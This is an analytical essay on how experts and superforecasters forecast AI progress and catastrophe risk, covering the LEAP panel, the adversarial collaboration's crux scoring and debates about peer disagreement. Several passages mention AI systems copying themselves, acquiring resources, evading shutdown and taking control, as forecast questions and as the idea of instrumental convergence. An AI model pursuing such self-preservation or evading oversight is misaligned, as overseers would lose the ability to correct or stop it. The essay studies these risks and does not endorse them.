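Suppose two experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist, and each thinks 10 and 30 per cent equally likely. In another pair, one expert is certain of 10 and the other is certain of 30. If an organiser combines the forecasts within each pair, the results are identical, with half the probability on 10 and half on 30. Yet the experts in the first pair agree completely. To tell such cases apart, Murphy and colleagues use a standard rule of statistics:

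total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

The total is 100 for both pairs, but it comes entirely from each expert's own uncertainty in the first pair and entirely from disagreement in the second.

Across the panel's questions of this type, uncertainty accounted for 49 per cent of the variation and disagreement for 51 per cent. On work hours in 2030, the median forecast was 18 per cent, but a quarter of the experts said 9 per cent or less and a quarter said 30 per cent or more. Disagreement accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47 per cent for 2030, so the experts' opinions diverged more for the later year. Profession explains little of this divergence, since computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy specialists gave broadly similar forecasts as groups.

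The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so the team can also tell a change of opinion from a change in who answered. AI Impacts could not do this when its median doubled. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought them closer to the experts. Of all participants, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15 per cent raised it by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point.

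### Forecasting what the panel will say

Some questions have no clear answer even after the date has passed. In 2030, for example, people may still disagree about whether progress in AI has been rapid. The institute therefore asks for a metaprediction, a forecast of what a panel will later say, which it can score by asking the panel. A similar question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

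Metapredictions are easy to misreport as predictions of the event itself. The organisers of the LEAP panel asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" progress, rather than "moderate" or "slow", as the best match at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported the average expert's answer, 23 per cent, as the chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match that scenario.

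Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, spotted the problem, and a critic who writes as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, analysed it. Three different quantities were in play:

| Quantity | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The probability that progress will be rapid | The report's main text |
| The probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | A footnote |
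| The percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid" | The question itself |

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. Panelists will not all judge the same events alike, so she expects 90 in every 100 to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 10 to choose it if progress is slower. Her average expectation is

0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 10 = 26.

She should therefore answer 26 per cent, although her own probability of rapid progress is 20 per cent. A colleague might give rapid progress a 5 per cent chance but expect 23 in every 100 panelists to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't happen. He would also answer about 26 per cent (0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 23). Their answers would be about the same, even though she thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as he does.

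The best answer also depends on how the organisers score answers. They penalise squared error, so the weighted average is the best answer. If they penalised absolute error instead, the first expert should answer 10, because she thinks that result is 80 per cent likely.

The footnote's version would have produced a different number. In titotal's example, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. He thinks the panel is 90 per cent likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20 per cent likely to choose it by mistake if progress isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36 per cent.

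Few panelists are likely to have worked through any of this. The question and its three scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can know which question respondents thought they were answering.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger and his colleagues defended the design because they want to measure the panel's accuracy, and a forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored. Karger gave the example of Bob, who is so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens, and argued that it is still useful to have Bob report what his peers will say. titotal replied that a single question cannot separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel, and suggested asking directly for the probability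 of rapid progress as well as a question that the institute can score.

That would be the better design. The correction made the sentence accurate but could not supply the probability most readers wanted. Karger is right that the report's main findings largely stand, since the error affected one question of 18 and other evidence supports them. titotal accepts this but points out that few of the other questions ask about AI progress in general.

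The correction does not address another objection from Bouchard, that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expects less than that can only predict votes for "slow", so the results cannot show how many experts doubt that AI will get that far.

### What the year 2050 means

For the panel's best-known forecast about AGI, made in spring 2026, the organisers asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. Their demanding definition of AGI required a commercially available system. In each mainly non-physical occupation, it would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost no more than five times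 as much as the equivalent human labour.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI has occurred. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median of 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047 on the same condition. The institute's heading shortens the expert result to a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050".

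The shorter version leaves out the 20 per cent chance that most panelists never agree before 2100. To see how much this matters, imagine a single expert whose answers are all equal to the medians. Her overall probabilities are the conditional ones multiplied by 0.8:

| By | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
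| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would think that the panel will probably not have agreed by 2050. She would reach even odds when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.8), which would be around 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 40 per cent by 2047. These figures are only illustrations, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. To find the panel's overall median, the institute would have to multiply each person's two answers together and then take the median of the results.

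A more sceptical expert might see only a 40 per cent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100, but also give 2050 as the conditional median. His overall probability of agreement by 2050 is then 20 per cent, and it stays below 50 per cent for the rest of the century. If a newspaper reported only the year, he and the first expert would appear to hold the same view.

The heading also refers to when AGI will arrive, but the experts were forecasting when the panel would agree that it had. Panelists may take years to recognise that a system meets the definition, or may disagree about whether it does, so an expert who expects AGI in 2045 could reasonably answer 2050. The institute has only committed to running LEAP for at least three years, so anyone forecasting what its panelists will think in the 2090s also has to guess who they will be.

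### Risk if progress is slow, and if it is rapid

Conditions can also make a disagreement clearer. In its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI in two of the scenarios. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

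| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose two experts accept both figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, assume that progress will be either slow or rapid. One gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, so her overall estimate is 3.6 per cent (0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 2). The other gives it an 80 per cent chance, so his is 8.4 per cent. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, but a survey that collected only their overall estimates would make them appear to disagree about how dangerous it is.

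Calculating an overall risk from the panel's answers requires knowing how likely the experts think each scenario is. The 23 per cent from the first survey does not provide this, because it estimates a share of panelists, not a probability. The answers also do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, since a world with slower progress might differ in other ways.

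Even in the rapid scenario, the median is slightly below the roughly 12 per cent that the tournament's experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular scenario. The two panels had different members, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried.

### How much argument the rationales contain

Participants in LEAP's first three surveys wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, including more than 600,000 by experts and superforecasters. AI Impacts collected far less about its respondents' reasons for a figure such as 5 per cent. However, the average expert rationale in LEAP is 92 words long, which is enough for a reason or two but not for a reply to a serious objection.

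The institute's summaries of these texts help locate disagreements. In the ninth survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose safeguards first. A policymaker could then examine, for example, how governments have responded to warnings in other industries, a question whose importance is not apparent from the medians.

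Karger makes a similar point in his interview with Rodriguez. He says a policymaker will find it hard to rely on a number from a group of strangers, and much easier to rely on analysts who explain which mechanisms they think are important. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, an essay that also promotes a forecasting system called FutureSearch, goes further. It claims that forecasters' reasons are often worth more than their final forecasts, but that most of this value is lost.

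A summary of reasons can still make it look as if panelists answered each other when each side only stated its own view. The ninth survey also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold back voluntarily. Each argument has an obvious reply, but the institute's summary doesn't include one from either side. To find out whether either group had an answer, the organisers would have to show each group the other's argument and publish the responses.

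## What happens when the two sides argue it out?

LEAP's ninth survey collected reasons from both sides but not their replies to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to get such replies in a smaller study in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven people who thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe and eleven who thought this very unlikely, and gave them eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together. They later described it in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

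### Who took part

The sceptics all came from the institute's 2022 persuasion tournament, where they had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers wanted the concerned group to be people who would probably put the risk above 10 per cent. They began with people suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then looked for other AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI.

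The organisers therefore chose the size of the gap in advance, and it does not measure how far apart AI researchers are in general. They also defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which machines took control but people remained numerous and rich would not count.

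Before the debate, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Participants then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

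### Forecasts before and after

| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, so the group's median rose slightly while its mean fell. By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2 per cent) was close to the lowest in the concerned group (2.4 per cent), but the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of more than 160.

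Even the concerned group's small shift may have owed little to the sceptics. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts cited policy responses to AI, though one of them said the change came mainly from thinking harder about regulation. One moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. The sixth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which seems more likely to have come from the debate. The organisers had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news without talking to opponents, so they couldn't tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

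To check whether the groups disagreed only about the chance of a few people surviving, the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years. The median sceptic gave that a 1 per cent chance, ten times the sceptics' initial figure for existential catastrophe, but the median concerned participant gave it 32 per cent.

### Could each side state the other's case?

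Critics suspected that the tournament's participants had not engaged with each other's arguments. To test this, the organisers asked everyone at the end of the 2023 project for the three best arguments on each side.

The answers matched well. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned participants attributed these same arguments to them. The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported that their opponents think it is technically difficult to give AI systems safe goals and expect competition to make companies careless. They also knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different aims tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

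The list of the concerned group's own arguments begins with the claim that survival would require many things to go right, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version omits it. The claim affects where the burden of proof lies. The sceptics' leading argument is that disaster is unlikely by default because many things would have to go wrong, but if survival depends on many things going right, disaster becomes the default. However, the claim rests on a single participant's remark, so its absence may not mean much.

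Rosenberg and colleagues treat the results as moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not sustain the groups' disagreement. They acknowledge that people may need more time to understand the other side more deeply than a summary requires. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, as people in controversies usually do.

### How to score a crux

The organisers wanted to find cruxes, which in this study are questions about future events whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts of about an hour.

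Call the catastrophe *U* and the crux event *C*. Each participant gave a probability for *U*, a probability for *C*, and a probability for *U* if *C* happens. The probability of *U* if *C* does not happen follows from these:

P(*U* | not-*C*) = [P(*U*) − P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*)] / [1 − P(*C*)].

In the organisers' example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28 per cent if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7 per cent.

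A crux is valuable to Alice if it would move her a long way and she thinks it might really happen. The study's measure of this is the value of information. The published figures fit the following formula, in which *K*(*p*, *q*) measures the size of a move from probability *q* to probability *p*:

value of information = P(*C*) × *K*(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not-*C*) × *K*(P(*U* | not-*C*), P(*U*)),

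where *K*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), with logarithms to base 10.

For Alice, the move up to 28 per cent has a size of 0.0080 and the move down to 15.7 per cent has a size of 0.0027. Their average, weighted by 0.35 and 0.65, is 0.0045. The most informative question possible, whether the catastrophe itself happens, would be worth 0.217 to her. Her crux is therefore worth about 2 per cent of the maximum, which was typical of the concerned group's best questions.

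The organisers chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than a change from 15 to 18 per cent. But the raw score for the second change is almost nine times as large as for the first. As a share of each person's maximum, the first change is about six times as large as the second. Comparisons between the two groups therefore make more sense in percentages of the maximum than in raw scores.

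Resolving a crux can also leave a forecast unchanged. In the data file of the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve gives a 15 per cent chance to a set of very damaging cyberattacks by 2030, but she puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent whether or not they happen.

### The best crux, worked through

The organisers used a second measure, the value of discrimination, to find out whether a crux would bring two people closer to agreement. It compares how much two people disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree once they know the answer. Eleven people on each side made 121 pairs of opponents.

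The question that promised to bring most pairs together concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (at the time, ARC Evals). Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that the best systems could devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation? For 49 of the 121 pairs, this was the best convergent crux. The middle pair, ranked by the share of disagreement it would remove, had the aliases Blake and Yael:

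| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The two disagree about how likely the finding is, so the organisers used a compromise. They converted each probability to odds (0.176 and 0.460), took the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product (0.285), and converted it back to a probability of 22.2 per cent. Call this *w*. If *D* is the disagreement between two estimates *a* and *b*, defined as *K*(*a*, *b*) + *K*(*b*, *a*), then

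value of discrimination = *D* now − [*w* × *D* if *C* happens + (1 − *w*) × *D* if it does not].

*D*, the measure of disagreement, is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 if testers found the abilities and fall to 0.401 if they did not. The weighted average of these two outcomes is 0.466, so resolving the crux would reduce *D* by about 0.026 on average, or 5.35 per cent of the present disagreement by the organisers' more exact calculation.

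Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. They appear to have taken 5.35 per cent off 22.7. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7, a fall of one point rather than 1.2. Either way, about 95 per cent of the disagreement would remain.

Yael should not expect the gap to shrink. Someone with coherent probabilities cannot expect her own estimate to fall, because the possible rises and falls, weighted by probability, cancel out. The average gap expected in 2030 is still 22.7 points by her probabilities, but 20.9 by Blake's, because he thinks she is more likely to get good news than she does. The expected convergence therefore depends on a compromise probability that neither of them holds.

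For most pairs, the two groups' estimates would not meet at a midpoint. If testers found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but they see only a 1 per cent chance of such a finding. If testers found nothing, the median concerned participant would go from 25 per cent to about 22.8. The expected convergence comes mainly from this small drop in the concerned group's estimate.

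A positive finding might not settle much either. A sceptic called James pointed out that a system could pass the test "only barely", and that a pass would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants said a pass would reassure them, because it would show that testers could catch such behaviour in time. The wording may also cause trouble, as one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the detailed criteria for a crux confusing and thought one requirement was far harder than the rest.

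The low percentages do not necessarily mean that participants were stubborn. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent cannot consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent or above, since that chance alone would put her present estimate above 0.1 per cent. Seven years of evidence may also be of little help in predicting events up to 2100. The organisers asked about one crux at a time, so nobody knows how much several surprises together would change participants' minds. No earlier study had used these measures on AI forecasts, so there is no standard for judging whether 5 per cent is low.

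### Questions that matter to only one side

The two groups mostly had different cruxes. This table gives the median answers for five of them. For comparison, the concerned group started with a risk estimate of 25 per cent and the sceptics with 0.1 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
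| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
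| Testers find the abilities in the METR question | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |

The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. The two groups gave the same probability that someone will solve it in theory by 2030, but they disagreed about how much a solution would reduce the risk. It would remove almost all of the concerned participants' worry but would not change the sceptics' estimates, since they were not relying on a theoretical solution to begin with.

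Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Those people were alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. They think this explanation is more likely than simple deference.

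The alignment researchers' opinions could also widen the gap between the groups. Riley, in the concerned group, started at 30 per cent and would move to 15 per cent if the researchers halved their estimates and to about 34 per cent if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001 per cent either way. With the same compromise weighting as before, their expected gap would grow from 30 points to about 33.

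Some popular topics turned out to be irrelevant to the typical participant's estimate of extinction risk. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4 per cent a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deployment.

### A thousand years instead of a century

The groups were much closer on some longer-range questions. Both thought that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90 per cent and the concerned group's was 88 per cent.

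They also gave similar answers about the next thousand years. The organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or reduce human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median was 40 per cent in the concerned group and 30 per cent among the sceptics. This question covered more outcomes and a longer period, so it is unclear which change brought the groups closer. Two people could also give the same total probability while worrying about different outcomes.

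The two groups differed mainly on timing. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it across the thousand years. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at most mental work this century but not to take over that role for another 350 years or so. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many less common tasks would still require humans. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this delay among the questions it has not fully answered.

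The word "sceptic" can mislead, because many of these participants called their own estimates worryingly high. One, Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that most of humanity would die. These two might support the same safety laws as Yael.

### Theory and precedent

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the groups' remaining disagreement to different expectations about how soon AI will far surpass people in everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it will be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They saw a deeper difference in the groups' starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Their opponents started from the history of other species, many of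 which died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed that last point. One thought it premature to call this a difference of worldview without checking whether the concerned participants also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they like. A second reader suggested that the difference comes from the debate itself, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the record, while someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it, usually with theory. To decide between these possibilities, the organisers would need to have the same people debate another subject, which they have said they would like to do.

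### Does ignorance explain scepticism?

An adversarial collaboration can examine 22 people closely but cannot show how common their views are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10 per cent responded.

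Field finds that beliefs about AI tend to cluster into two sets. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

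Field calls these clusters, but they come from correlations between answers, which can arise even if most respondents' views fall between the two. Many people did not fit neatly into either set. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

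He also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Another 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, though the paper's abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests, based on results like these, that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

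The reverse is at least as plausible, since people who already worry about AI have more reason than others to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. The correlation would be the same either way, and it was fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

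Recruitment may have produced part of the link between familiarity and concern. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and the averages Field reports for them fit a group of only seven people. If 20 of 100 other researchers knew a term, and half of those who knew it and half of those who didn't called the risks overstated, familiarity and concern would be unrelated. Adding seven safety researchers who all knew the term and all disagreed that the risks were overstated would lower agreement among those who knew it from 50 to 37 per cent.

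Field's own experiment is a better test because it changed what people had read. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance. However, people can learn only a little from less than five minutes of reading, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

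The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had far more exposure to the arguments. After a median of 80 hours, with recommended reading and access to specialists, they could explain instrumental convergence and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for these eleven people's scepticism, though it may explain other cases. The organisers picked people who had remained sceptical through a months-long tournament, so anyone easily persuaded by the arguments would probably not have qualified.

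### Should they have moved closer?

Philosophers have debated what someone should do when an epistemic peer, a person with equally good evidence and judgement, reaches a different conclusion. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines friends dividing a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each of them owes $43, and another gets $45. The two are usually equally good at arithmetic. Christensen thinks each should take the other's answer about as seriously as her own. Either may discount the other's answer only if she has a reason independent of the disputed calculation, such as knowing that her friend is very tired.

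Adam Elga defends a similar conciliatory view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). In his version, each person should ask what probability she would have given, before working on the problem, to being the one who was right if the two disagreed. If they are peers, that probability is one half.

If the median members of the two groups had regarded each other as peers and given both final estimates equal weight, averaging the probabilities would have brought them to about 10 per cent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as the organisers did in scoring cruxes, would have brought them to 1.7 per cent. The conciliatory view does not by itself determine which method to use, but neither group came close to either figure.

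Elga argues on their behalf that in a messy dispute, such as the one over abortion, opponents usually disagree about many related matters too, so each already considers the other less reliable on the subject. If Yael thinks Blake is wrong about theoretical arguments, AI goals and how governments will react, she would never have counted him as a peer on the risk of catastrophe, and he can say the same about her.

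Christensen's demand for independent reasons makes this harder to accept. Setting aside everything in dispute, Yael knows more about AI and Blake probably has a better forecasting record. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-range risk. None of this clearly favours either of them, so a strict conciliationist would expect both to move much further than they did. But the groups knew roughly what their opponents thought before the project began. If they had already allowed for it, as Hinton did when he lowered his estimate, they had less reason to do so again.

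Thomas Kelly defends a steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), arguing that someone who has assessed the evidence correctly need not change their view just because a peer has assessed it badly. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he gives a peer's opinion some weight but holds that the original evidence still counts, so the person who judged it better should move less. If the arguments support a risk of about 20 per cent, the concerned group was right to stay near its figure and the sceptics should have moved, and if they support 0.1 per cent, the reverse is true. Unless the two groups had different evidence, Kelly's view could therefore justify at most one of them in holding firm, and a policymaker cannot tell from the forecasts which one.

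An orthodox Bayesian could excuse both groups, because one started out expecting slow change and the other started out expecting intelligent species to displace less intelligent ones. The study's results fit this account well, but they cannot show that the starting points were reasonable.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably no exception. He added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by giving up their view, because it makes their work some of the most important in history. His argument is a fair reason for the concerned group to be less confident. But the organisers selected these forecasters because they were sceptical, so their failure to change their minds is weaker evidence than it would be from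 forecasters chosen at random. Most of them were also not AI specialists and may have lacked the knowledge to judge the technical steps.

### What an argument can establish

The adversarial collaboration cannot show which group is right or how many researchers would side with each. With only 22 participants, chance could also have changed the ranking of most of the cruxes. Its advantage over a survey is that it can rule out explanations for the disagreement. The participants still disagreed even though they shared a definition, had weeks to question each other, and could mostly explain what their opponents believed.

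It also produced a way to test the participants, who recorded in advance how each event would change their estimates. If testers report no dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, Yael should lower her estimate from 23 per cent to about 19. If she leaves it unchanged, she will need to explain what else she learned, or why the question mattered less to her than she thought.

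## Is the dispute over AI catastrophe a controversy by these tests?

The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration argued because an organiser had recruited and paired them. Most argument about AI catastrophe has no organiser. It takes place in newsletters, open letters, podcasts and comment sections, and outsiders often treat it as one quarrel between people who are worried and people who are not. It covers at least four separate claims:

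1. Advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. AI will match people at most work by a certain date.
3. Probabilities of such a catastrophe are reliable enough to guide policy.
4. P(doom) has a particular value, such as 10 per cent.

People can accept one of these claims and reject another. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, is a prominent critic of the third claim. Yet in a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said existential threats from AI were a valid thing to worry about and he was glad people were researching them.

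### Can the probabilities guide policy?

In July 2024 Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They objected to governments basing policy on forecasts of extinction, but not to forecasting it as an academic exercise. They argued that a state that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, has to justify the restriction to the people it burdens, and may not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose estimate supports such a policy must therefore be able to explain the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor considered three kinds of explanation and rejected all of them for AI.

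The most familiar way to estimate a risk is induction from similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the answer by 20 per cent. For a political event, such as a country leaving the euro, it is less clear which cases are similar, but forecasters can still compare it with failed negotiations and abandoned treaties. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and whether people would lose control of it.

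Deduction from a trusted model can partly make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Forecasters have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it does not help establish whether people could control such a machine.

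That leaves personal judgement. A forecaster might defend it by citing a good record, but a record of calling elections correctly would not make anyone believe the same forecaster about an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument that a record cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Their example has two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would an evaluator need for a 95 per cent chance that the accurate forecaster scores better?

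The floor, *ε*, is 0.01. It matters for only one event in a hundred, and the loss on each of those is small. If the evaluator scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the difference in average scores is of the order of *ε*². Chance gives the scores a variance of about 0.1, so the evaluator needs of the order of 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to detect the difference. With the squared penalty that some forecasting prizes use, the difference is of the order of *ε*³, and the evaluator needs about 1/*ε*⁶ forecasts, or a trillion.

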